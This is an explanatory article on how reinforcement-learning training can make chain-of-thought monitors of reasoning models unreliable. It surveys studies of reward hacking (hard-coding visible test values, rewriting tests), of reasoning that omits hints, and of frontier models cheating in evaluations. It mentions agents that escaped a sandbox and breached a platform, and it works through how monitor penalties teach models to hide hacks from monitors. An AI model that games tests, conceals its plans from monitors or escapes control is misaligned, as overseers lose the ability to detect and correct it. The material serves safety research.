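# How training can make chain-of-thought monitors unreliable

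## How reasoning models are trained and monitored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer or takes an action. Because most of this text is in ordinary language, a developer can have a second program, called a CoT monitor, read it for signs that the model is cheating on a task, deceiving a user or sabotaging its work. The monitor is usually another language model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, recommends investing in CoT monitors alongside existing safety methods. It also warns that some misbehaviour gets past the monitors and that the approach may be fragile.

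Training is one source of that fragility, because it changes what a model writes as well as what it does. Suppose a monitor flags 125 out of 1,000 attempts at a set of coding tasks for cheating, and after some weeks of further training it flags 65. The model may be cheating less, or it may be cheating as often as before but no longer writing the sentences that revealed the cheating. Either could explain the drop, so to find out which happened, a developer has to measure how many attempts involved cheating without relying on the monitor.

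### The training loop

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its model of that name. DeepSeek trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It sampled 16 rollouts for each question, where a rollout is one complete attempt, including both reasoning and output. A grader (any program or model whose score feeds into the reward) then scored each rollout. It compared the final answer with the known one for mathematics, and ran the program against test cases for code. A second reward, weighted equally, went to rollouts that kept their reasoning between designated tags, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

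The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculates an "advantage" for each of the 16 rollouts. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, leaving the formatting reward aside, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable. A limit on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, keep one lucky batch from changing the model too much. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, each with 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 questions).

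Rewarding a model only for its final answer also changes the reasoning that monitors read. When only the outcome is scored, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout (*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reasoning is part of the rollout, and often the longest part, so a grader that checks only the last line of an answer still drives changes in thousands of reasoning tokens. The effect was large in R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave no reward for long reasoning, yet the responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and more exploration of alternatives, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

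OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats this as grounds for some optimism. Training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, and as long as nobody penalises the reasoning for its content, a plan to cheat can appear there without lowering the reward. That argument holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself. It fails most directly under monitor pressure, where the reward depends on a monitor's assessment of the CoT, but some published training recipes also apply milder forms of reward to the reasoning. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the CoT that were in the target language, and its harmlessness reward model read the entire response, including the reasoning.

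### Reward hacking

The same update also reinforces reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the grader runs three tests, on 7, 12 and 13, which the model can see. A program that returns "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else passes all three but fails a hidden test on 11. The rollout still earns full reward, so the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the special-cased code and any reasoning in which the model planned it.

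A coding agent can hack its reward by opening the file of test cases, finding the expected input–output pairs and writing code that returns the listed outputs instead of computing them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) lists this as a standard type of hack. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) define the general case with two quantities. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward measures whether the model solved the task. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

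To study this, researchers built an arithmetic puzzle with two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and let the model edit both. They trained the model on the test result plus a basic formatting reward, and computed the true reward separately, only for evaluation. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. The researchers repeated the training with the models that had not, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. Reinforcement learning then amplified this small amount of hacking. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in 96% of cases, almost always by rewriting the test so that it passed any answer.

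A program can fail a hidden test without being a hack. An ordinary attempt at the prime function that mistakenly counts 1 as prime would also pass the visible tests on 7, 12 and 13 and fail a hidden one. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to ordinary coding problems, with up to three visible tests each, they had a language model check the code for hardcoded answers or values copied from the visible tests. The code alone does not always show whether a failure comes from a bug or a hack, because the difference depends partly on how the model arrived at the program. The CoT is one of the few places where a reader might find that out.

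### What a monitor reads and returns

A monitor receives some record of the rollout and a question about whether it shows a particular property, such as tampering with the tests, and returns a verdict. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compared monitors that saw only the CoT, monitors that saw only the actions (tool calls, tool responses and the final answer) and monitors that saw everything, which is the kind OpenAI generally uses. Most of the tests used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Monitors that saw only the CoT did considerably better than monitors that saw only the actions, so losing the evidence in the reasoning would make monitoring much less effective.

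By late October 2026, OpenAI had such monitors on all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations and on internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layers of monitoring. Small classifiers called activation probes screen the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, and an investigating agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags. On frontier training runs, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewer.

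OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached the platform. One replay of a known incident is weak evidence of how often the system misses problems. It is probably more important that these monitors operate inside the training runs and read reasoning that those same runs are changing.

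### Faithfulness and monitorability

A CoT is not a complete record of the computation behind an answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the CoT reflects that computation, and "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. One can easily be high while the other is low. Suppose the whole CoT for the prime function is: "The tests are 7, 12 and 13. Just return the right values for those." This leaves out how the model located the tests, whether it considered a general method, and nearly everything that went on in the network's activations. It is a poor account of the computation, but it is all a monitor needs to detect that the model gamed the tests.

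Guan and colleagues therefore argue that most practical monitoring does not require faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly argues that no CoT can or should reflect every detail, and that a monitor should be asked whether a given attribute was among the key factors behind the answer. The CoT must still mention those factors, and one that left out the plan to return the three values would have omitted the one fact that mattered.

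Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful CoT in French and a monitor that cannot read French. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a less artificial case, in which an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step helps produce the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. Its labels matched the human ones 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

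The causal part of that result is borderline (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts), and judging whether a security analysis is technically right is probably harder than spotting a plan to game a test. Still, the jury had all the information it needed and judged poorly. So a monitor's failure is weak evidence about the reasoning until someone has tried a better monitor on the same text.

### Recall, false positives and g-mean²

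For example, a monitor might check 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 contain hacks and 900 are innocent, and flag 80 of the hacks and 45 of the innocent rollouts. Its recall, the share of real misbehaviour it flags, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent rollouts it flags, is 45/900 = 0.05. Guan and colleagues combine the two in a measure called g-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of innocent rollouts left unflagged. In this example, g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

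A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Plain accuracy is a bad guide because a monitor that flags nothing would still be right about 90% of these rollouts.

This monitor raises 125 flags in total. The table compares that starting point with two hypothetical outcomes of further training, both of which reduce the count to 65.

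| | Before | Hacking falls | Evidence disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent rollouts | 900 | 980 | 900 |
| Hacks flagged | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Innocent rollouts flagged | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| Total flags | 125 | 65 | 65 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| g-mean² | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

If hacking falls, the monitor works as well as before and g-mean² stays the same. If the evidence disappears, the model hacks as much as before and the monitor performs worse than chance. F1, a more common score that averages recall with the share of flags that are correct, would be misleading here. In the column where hacking falls, it drops from 0.71 to 0.38 because hacks are rarer, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because it allows comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates.

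G-mean² can also mislead in live use because it doesn't account for how rare hacks are. If only one rollout in 10,000 is a hack, a false-positive rate of 0.05 means about 500 false alarms for each actual hack, yet g-mean² is still 0.76. Guan and colleagues expect their monitors' false-positive rate to be lower on production traffic than in their tests, but they had not calibrated for it.

### Why ground truth is scarce

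Every figure in the table except the total number of flags depends on ground truth, an independent label for whether each rollout was a hack. These labels can be easy to get in a constructed task. *Countdown-Code* checks the true answer with a few lines of arithmetic. Guan and colleagues used coding problems that are impossible to solve as stated, for instance because they demand an unachievable running time. If the tests pass, the model must have subverted them.

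Labels quickly become less reliable outside such designs, and some problems appear even in purpose-built tests. In two of Guan and colleagues' environments, the monitors often flagged a model that had attempted sabotage and failed. The labels counted those rollouts as innocent, so reasonable flags were recorded as false positives, and the researchers had to filter part of the data. In the study of disclosure channels for coding agents, the model that judged the code saw the final program but not the history of tool calls, and it needed a separate category for solutions whose correctness nobody could fully verify. Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. The two annotators whom Li and colleagues compared agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

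In live operation, there are usually no verified labels to check a monitor against. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) relays a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that reliable ground-truth datasets are often unavailable at scale. Random review helps somewhat. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes for further checking, which gives some idea of what the probes miss. But the reviewer is a model that relies partly on the same reasoning text. If training has removed the evidence from that text, the reviewer can use only the conversation and the actions.

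OpenAI notes that as alignment improves, models may misbehave less often in tests, which leaves fewer examples for evaluating monitors. This makes recall harder to measure, because one more missed hack lowers it by 20 percentage points in a sample with five hacks, compared with one point in a sample with 100.

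## Reasoning that leaves things out before any pressure is applied

A monitor can miss a hack because of obfuscation, where training removes incriminating content from the reasoning while the behaviour continues. It can also miss one because of baseline unfaithfulness, where the reasoning omitted that content before any training pressure was applied to it. A developer who overlooks baseline unfaithfulness will overestimate how many omissions training caused.

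In the best-known measurement of baseline unfaithfulness, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention a hint that has just changed their answer. Turpin and colleagues had shown in 2023 that biasing features of a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, can change a model's answers without appearing in its CoT (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut CoTs short and found that the answer changed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

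### The hint test

Chen and colleagues first ask the model a multiple-choice question from one of two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Suppose the model answers B. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to D. If the model still answers B, they discard the case because the hint had no visible effect. If it switches to D, they check whether the CoT mentions the hint. For example, if the hint changes the answer on 80 of 200 questions and the CoT mentions the hint in 20 of those 80, the mention rate is 25%.

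Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. Young later repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with the same six types but worded the hints more explicitly. The table describes Young's versions, with D as the hinted answer.

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Share of switched answers where the CoT acknowledged the hint (Young) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose D in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
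| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that list D as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A note that the grading program expects D | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | A claim that unauthorised access to the answer key revealed D | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | Reordered options, with the hinted answer always first | Left out of the comparison |

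### What the rates depend on

In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The CoTs that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. NDTV quotes Anthropic's conclusion that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". "Hide" is too strong, because the test shows that the CoT left out something that affected the answer, but not that the model was trying to conceal it.

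The percentages also depend heavily on the details of the test. Acknowledgment rates for Young's 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its original rate. Young suggests three reasons: the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The results also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers, while a combination of keyword rules and a three-model panel found one in 82.6%. For the sycophancy hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Quoting 25% or 39% as the general rate at which reasoning models mention what influenced them therefore reads too much into one set of hints and one judge.

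Some of the omissions may be due to chance. A model undecided between B and D might switch answers on a second attempt even if the hint had no effect, and then there would be no influence from the hint to mention. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises this problem with an earlier version of Anthropic's test. It adds that Anthropic's later correction for guessing may not work in every case.

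Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the word "unfaithful". They argue that any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out, so a CoT that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. To test this, they sampled many CoTs for each question. With the professor hint, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%. With metadata hints, the extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

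This is a reasonable defence of the CoT as an explanation, but it doesn't help a monitor much. In live operation, the monitor usually has one CoT per action, and if that CoT omits the hint, it doesn't help that another sample would have included it.

Even the "baseline" part needs a qualification for R1, because DeepSeek's harmlessness reward had already put some training pressure on its reasoning.

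### Reward hacks that models seldom mention

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in settings that allowed reward hacking. The models learned to exploit the hints more often, but according to Young, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young takes this figure as a sign that outcome-based training separates a model's behaviour from its stated reasoning, but it is weak evidence on its own. To show that training removed mentions of the hacks, researchers would need a higher mention rate from before the models learned to hack, and Young describes a rate that stayed below 2%. It is at least as likely that the hacks became common while the reasoning stayed as uninformative about them as before.

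Either way, if 90 of 100 rollouts contain a hack and the reasoning mentions 2% of those hacks, a developer who relies on the CoT alone will see fewer than two of them.

### Cheating in real evaluations

Planted hints are artificial, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested are now old. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which presents evidence from its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model has to hack into a simulated environment to find a hidden string of characters. AISI classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label doesn't imply an intent to deceive, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

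An automated monitor read the full record of each attempt, both reasoning and actions. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating.

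Models often did not reason about the cheating in their CoT. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, the CoT showed the model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead with it. Asking the models afterwards was not reliable either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules, and a model that believes an action is allowed has little reason to discuss whether it is cheating.

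AISI's findings on reasoning cover only three of the five models whose cheating rates it measured, because it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It also tested finished models, so the results don't show whether the omissions were there from the start or came from training. They do show that in 2026 a monitor could not count on frontier models to mention their cheating in their reasoning, even when they had not been told to hide it.

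### When a model has to think in text

A hint that simply states the answer is a poor test of misbehaviour that takes planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why, based on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Information from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next token. A long enough chain of consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to think out loud, but it doesn't need to, and tests of faithfulness usually don't separate the need from the tendency.

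METR built a test that separated clues a model could work out without a CoT from clues that required one. It measured the probability that a model gave to the correct reading of each clue when it had no CoT. A clue was "trivial" if that probability was at least 99%, and it required a CoT if the probability was 1% or less. The three Anthropic hints that METR replicated were trivial for every model. METR also wrote 131 clues, some of which were hard to decipher, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

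In 21,272 runs where the clue required a CoT, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned using the clue. This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the lenient standard because the steps are visible, even though the model made up the dream. When METR required the CoT to mention the clue, models were not reliable even on complex clues, so a task hard enough to make a model write out its steps may not make it say honestly where they came from.

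METR also asked OpenAI's o3 to detect clue use from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, which gives a g-mean² of about 0.96. It did almost as well on trivial clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no working leads up to it. This is good evidence that a monitor can succeed even when the reasoning omits the clue, at least on problems like these.

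In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models learned to exploit loopholes during reinforcement learning. A CoT monitor caught the models that had to do some computation to use a loophole, but missed those that used direct hints or a flaw in the reward model. All of these models eventually earned close to full reward, so the hacks the monitor missed worked about as well as those it caught.

Making the reasoning necessary doesn't always work so well, though. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models four kinds of task, such as choosing a flight, and added an irrelevant detail that could sway the answer. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, a monitor caught 60–94% of the changed answers, because the CoT tended to mention the instruction. When the prompt only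 mentioned the detail in passing, detection fell by 41–46 percentage points on two of the four kinds of task. G-mean² was 0.16 on the everyday choices and 0.18 on hard exam questions, both below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip, even though the monitor had been told what to look for.

The researchers then split the detail into a chain of facts that the models could connect only by reasoning. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%, which supports METR's argument, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. For the three Claude models, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the detail. The tasks may also explain part of the gap with METR's results. There are many legitimate reasons to prefer one airline, so the final choice looks normal even when an irrelevant detail decided it.

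*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* shows more directly that a model's reasoning can leave out details its answer depends on. In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions that it had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a CoT. The researchers removed the patient's sex from the prompt and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it. If the rate were 50% with the detail and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers would have depended on the detail. In the real data, at least 19% of correct answers depended on sex and at least 24% on another clinical attribute, but the reasoning almost never used either one openly.

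Most of the influence of the patient's sex seems to have come through the reasoning itself, rather than from the model silently adding that detail after working out most of the diagnosis in text. The researchers tested this by taking reasoning that the model had produced without the detail and inserting the detail just as the model settled on an answer. This late insertion had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other attribute. The researchers leave open whether the detail shifted many steps slightly or entered at a few isolated points.

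The paper distinguishes a CoT that is necessary for the answer from one in which the model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. It predicts that monitors will work in the second case, given enough steps, but does not test this. The models tested had at most 31 billion parameters and the behaviour was harmless, so the result shows that such failures can happen but does not establish how common they are in frontier models.

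I think the hint experiments are a poor guide to how often a monitor would miss a long plan for sabotage, which a model would probably have to work out in text. They are more relevant to misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as hard-coding the right values for three visible tests. Much reward hacking may also take little thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

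### Where the miss rate starts

In these experiments, monitors' starting miss rates ranged from under 1% for METR's detector to 88% for Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor on everyday choices. Suppose a monitor misses 60 of 100 hacks after some new training. The increase to explain is 15 hacks if it missed 45 before, and there is no increase if it already missed 60.

The baseline miss rate has to come from the same monitor, on the same kind of task and the same kind of hack, because miss rates vary so much across all three. Researchers can, for example, measure it on a control model that goes through the same training without the pressure on its reasoning, then subtract it from the miss rate they observe.

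## Models rewarded for reasoning that a monitor does not flag

A developer with a working CoT monitor may apply monitor pressure in training, lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalising flagged reasoning improved a model's behaviour at first. According to Khalifa and colleagues' account of the result, under stronger optimisation the model kept hacking at high rates, but its CoT no longer revealed the hacks.

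### The incentive

Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracts 1 if the monitor flags the CoT. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time and the monitor never flags it, so its average reward is 0.30. A hack passes 95% of the time. If the model states its plan to hack in the CoT, the monitor flags it 90% of the time, and the average reward is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If the model doesn't mention the hack in the CoT, the monitor flags it only 5% of the time, and the average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

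Now suppose the developer removes the monitor from the reward and instead subtracts 1 when hidden tests detect a hack. The tests detect 90% of hacks, regardless of what the CoT contains.

| Attempt | No penalty | Penalty for flagged reasoning | Penalty for the hack itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open hack | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unmentioned hack | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

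With no penalty, a model earns more reward by hacking than by working honestly, and it gains nothing by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. With the penalty on reasoning, it earns the most by hacking without mentioning it. Honest work earns the most only with the penalty on the hack itself.

The same numbers can produce an early improvement followed by a relapse, because GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. If a group has eight honest attempts, seven open hacks and one unmentioned hack, and each gets its average reward from the middle column, the group average is about 0.23. Honest attempts are slightly above it (+0.07) and open hacks are below it (−0.18), so the update moves the model away from open hacking. The unmentioned hack is far above the average (+0.67), but it is still rare. Later, when the open hacks have gone, a group might contain 15 honest attempts and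 one unmentioned hack. Honest attempts are then below the group average, which has risen to about 0.34, so the update makes them less likely.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor does not flag can teach it to leave its plan out of the CoT, even if it does not know that the monitor exists. Some CoTs already leave out the plan before this training begins, and the updates reinforce those rollouts.

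In this example, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a hack as long as more than 65% of hacks are penalised, since 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. This has to hold for the hardest hack to detect among those the model might learn. A monitor with 90% recall on current hacks gives no protection if it would catch only 5% of the hacks that training is about to produce. Hidden tests also miss some hacks, and by the same arithmetic, a hack that passes them would earn more than an honest attempt. But the model can't pass hidden tests by rewriting its CoT. It has to change the program, and if the tests are thorough, the easiest way to pass them may be to solve the problem.

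### A coding model trained against a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly this situation using MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. The researchers showed the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of the tests in the prompt and held back the third. They first fine-tuned it on programs that passed the two visible tests and failed the third, so that it would hack often enough to study. These examples contained only code, so they did not teach the model to write misleading reasoning.

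During reinforcement learning, a program that passed both visible tests earned a reward of 1. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as the monitor, reading the problem and the CoT but not the code. The reward increased by 1 if the monitor found no sign of hacking and decreased by 1 if it did. An empty CoT added 0.5 instead.

Hacking fell over roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps and then came back, along with CoTs that misled the monitor. The researchers also trained models without the monitor's verdict, and others that earned a reward only for passing all three tests. These are the averages at the end of training, over three runs of each kind:

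| What earned reward | Hacking | Truly solved | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Visible tests and the monitor's verdict | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| All three tests | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% |

The first row is the control needed to separate obfuscation from baseline unfaithfulness. Nearly every rollout in that row was a hack, so the monitor must have caught at least 92% of the hacks to reach 92.5% accuracy. Without monitor pressure, then, these models' reasoning usually revealed their hacks. In the second row, 28% of rollouts were not hacks, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate as the real one.

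MBPP gives the clearest comparison of the paper's tasks, because on two others monitor accuracy fell steeply even when the reward did not include a monitor. The third row supports penalising the hack itself or withholding reward for it. However, the same three tests determined both the reward and the label, so any hack that passed all three would not have been counted.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained three more models by the same recipe and kept the one that hacked most, because they wanted to test a repair on a model that obfuscated heavily. They then gave it four attempts at each of 192 problems left out of training.

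Of the 768 attempts, 663 (86.3%) were hacks and 11.2% solved the problem. The monitor flagged 9 of the 663 hacks and 3 of the other 105 attempts. Its recall was therefore 1.4% and its false-positive rate 2.9%, which gives a g-mean² of about 0.013, far below the 0.25 expected from flipping a coin. A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen 12 flags in 768 attempts and might have concluded that the model almost never cheated. This was the worst of three models, so its result is better read as an extreme case than a typical one.

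The hidden test exposed these hacks because it ran the program on an input the model had not seen. A function that hard-codes the right values for 7, 12 and 13 fails on 11, even if the CoT describes a valid method for finding primes. The label depends on what the code does, so the reasoning cannot change it.

The hidden test can still misclassify individual attempts, since programs that fail it because of an ordinary bug also count as hacks. Bugs can't explain much of an 86% hacking rate, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 69% of the MBPP training problems on its first attempt before this training.

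The models under monitor pressure also wrote the longest CoTs in the MBPP experiments. Their reasoning looked sensible, but their code didn't follow it. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated how completely the CoTs covered the route to the answer on a scale from 0 to 4. The models under pressure averaged 1.7, compared with 0.8 for those trained on the visible tests alone. Both groups got full marks for legibility. A developer who judged the reasoning by how complete and clear it looked would therefore have preferred the models that the monitor could no longer read correctly.

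Anwar and colleagues found the same general pattern when they used a Llama model as the monitor and when they trained three other small models, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and a stronger monitor might have caught some of what the small ones missed. The task also made concealment easy, because writing a CoT raised Qwen's success rate on the MBPP training problems by only about one percentage point, so its reasoning could diverge from its code with little loss in performance.

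### Penalising the hack itself

Khalifa and colleagues tried the other kind of penalty on *Countdown-Code*, their arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both the solution and the test. They used the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned on slightly contaminated examples and went on to hack in 96% of cases. A rollout earned 1 if it passed the test and solved the puzzle, 1 − p if it passed without solving the puzzle, and 0 if it failed the test. They tried p = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

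All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. A detected hack still receives some reward, so an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 1 − p. That threshold is 25% at p = 0.75 but 75% at p = 0.25, which may be why the smallest penalty was the least effective. The share of puzzles that the model truly solved also recovered and kept rising. Instructions in the prompt not to tamper with the tests cut hacking faster, but the stricter version reduced true solutions to zero, so a low hacking rate can also occur when a model has stopped solving puzzles.

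The outcome differed from MBPP mainly because the detector did not use the CoT. It compared the test result with the true arithmetic answer. The researchers point out that comparing the files before and after would also work, since the only way to hack this puzzle is to edit a file. Every successful hack incurred the penalty p whether or not the CoT mentioned it, so the penalty gave no advantage to rollouts that did not mention it.

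The improvement carried over to other benchmarks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hacking rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems. GPT-5-nano identified these hacks from the code and the tests, so the drop can't be explained by models mentioning their hacks less in their reasoning. The penalty in training had targeted edits to the files, but the hacks on HumanEval were of a different kind, with models copying values from the visible tests. Still, the penalised model hacked about five times as often on HumanEval as the model did before any of this training, when its rate was 0.03.

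Few real tasks have a detector this good. *Countdown-Code* covers only overt, single-turn hacks, and comparing files would miss the special-cased programs in the MBPP experiment, which don't tamper with any files. When a developer can check a fixed set of examples but not every rollout, Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the fine-tuning data instead. They removed the 1.2% of examples that contained hacks and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any method they tried.

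### Monitor pressure without concealment

Monitor pressure did not always lead to concealment, even on MBPP. In one variant, Anwar and colleagues kept the monitor's verdict in the reward and added a term worth +1 if the verdict matched the hidden-test label and −1 if it didn't. An unflagged hack then earns 1 for the visible tests, 1 for the clean verdict and −1 for the mismatch, a total of 1. A flagged hack also earns 1 (1 − 1 + 1). An honest attempt that the monitor clears earns 3 if it passes the visible tests and 2 if it fails them, so hacking earns less whether or not the CoT admits to it. These runs ended with 5.5% hacking and 94.4% monitor accuracy.

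Rewarding correct verdicts requires a true label for every rollout, and a developer who has those labels could penalise hacks directly. The method may also be unreliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites an earlier study by MacDermott and colleagues that found only limited and inconsistent gains, and suggests that a yes-or-no signal gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

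The paper's main proposal needs no labels. It adds a reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable, based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For a prompt x, the model writes 16 CoTs (z₁ to z₁₆), each followed by an output. The estimate for rollout i, with output oᵢ, is

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

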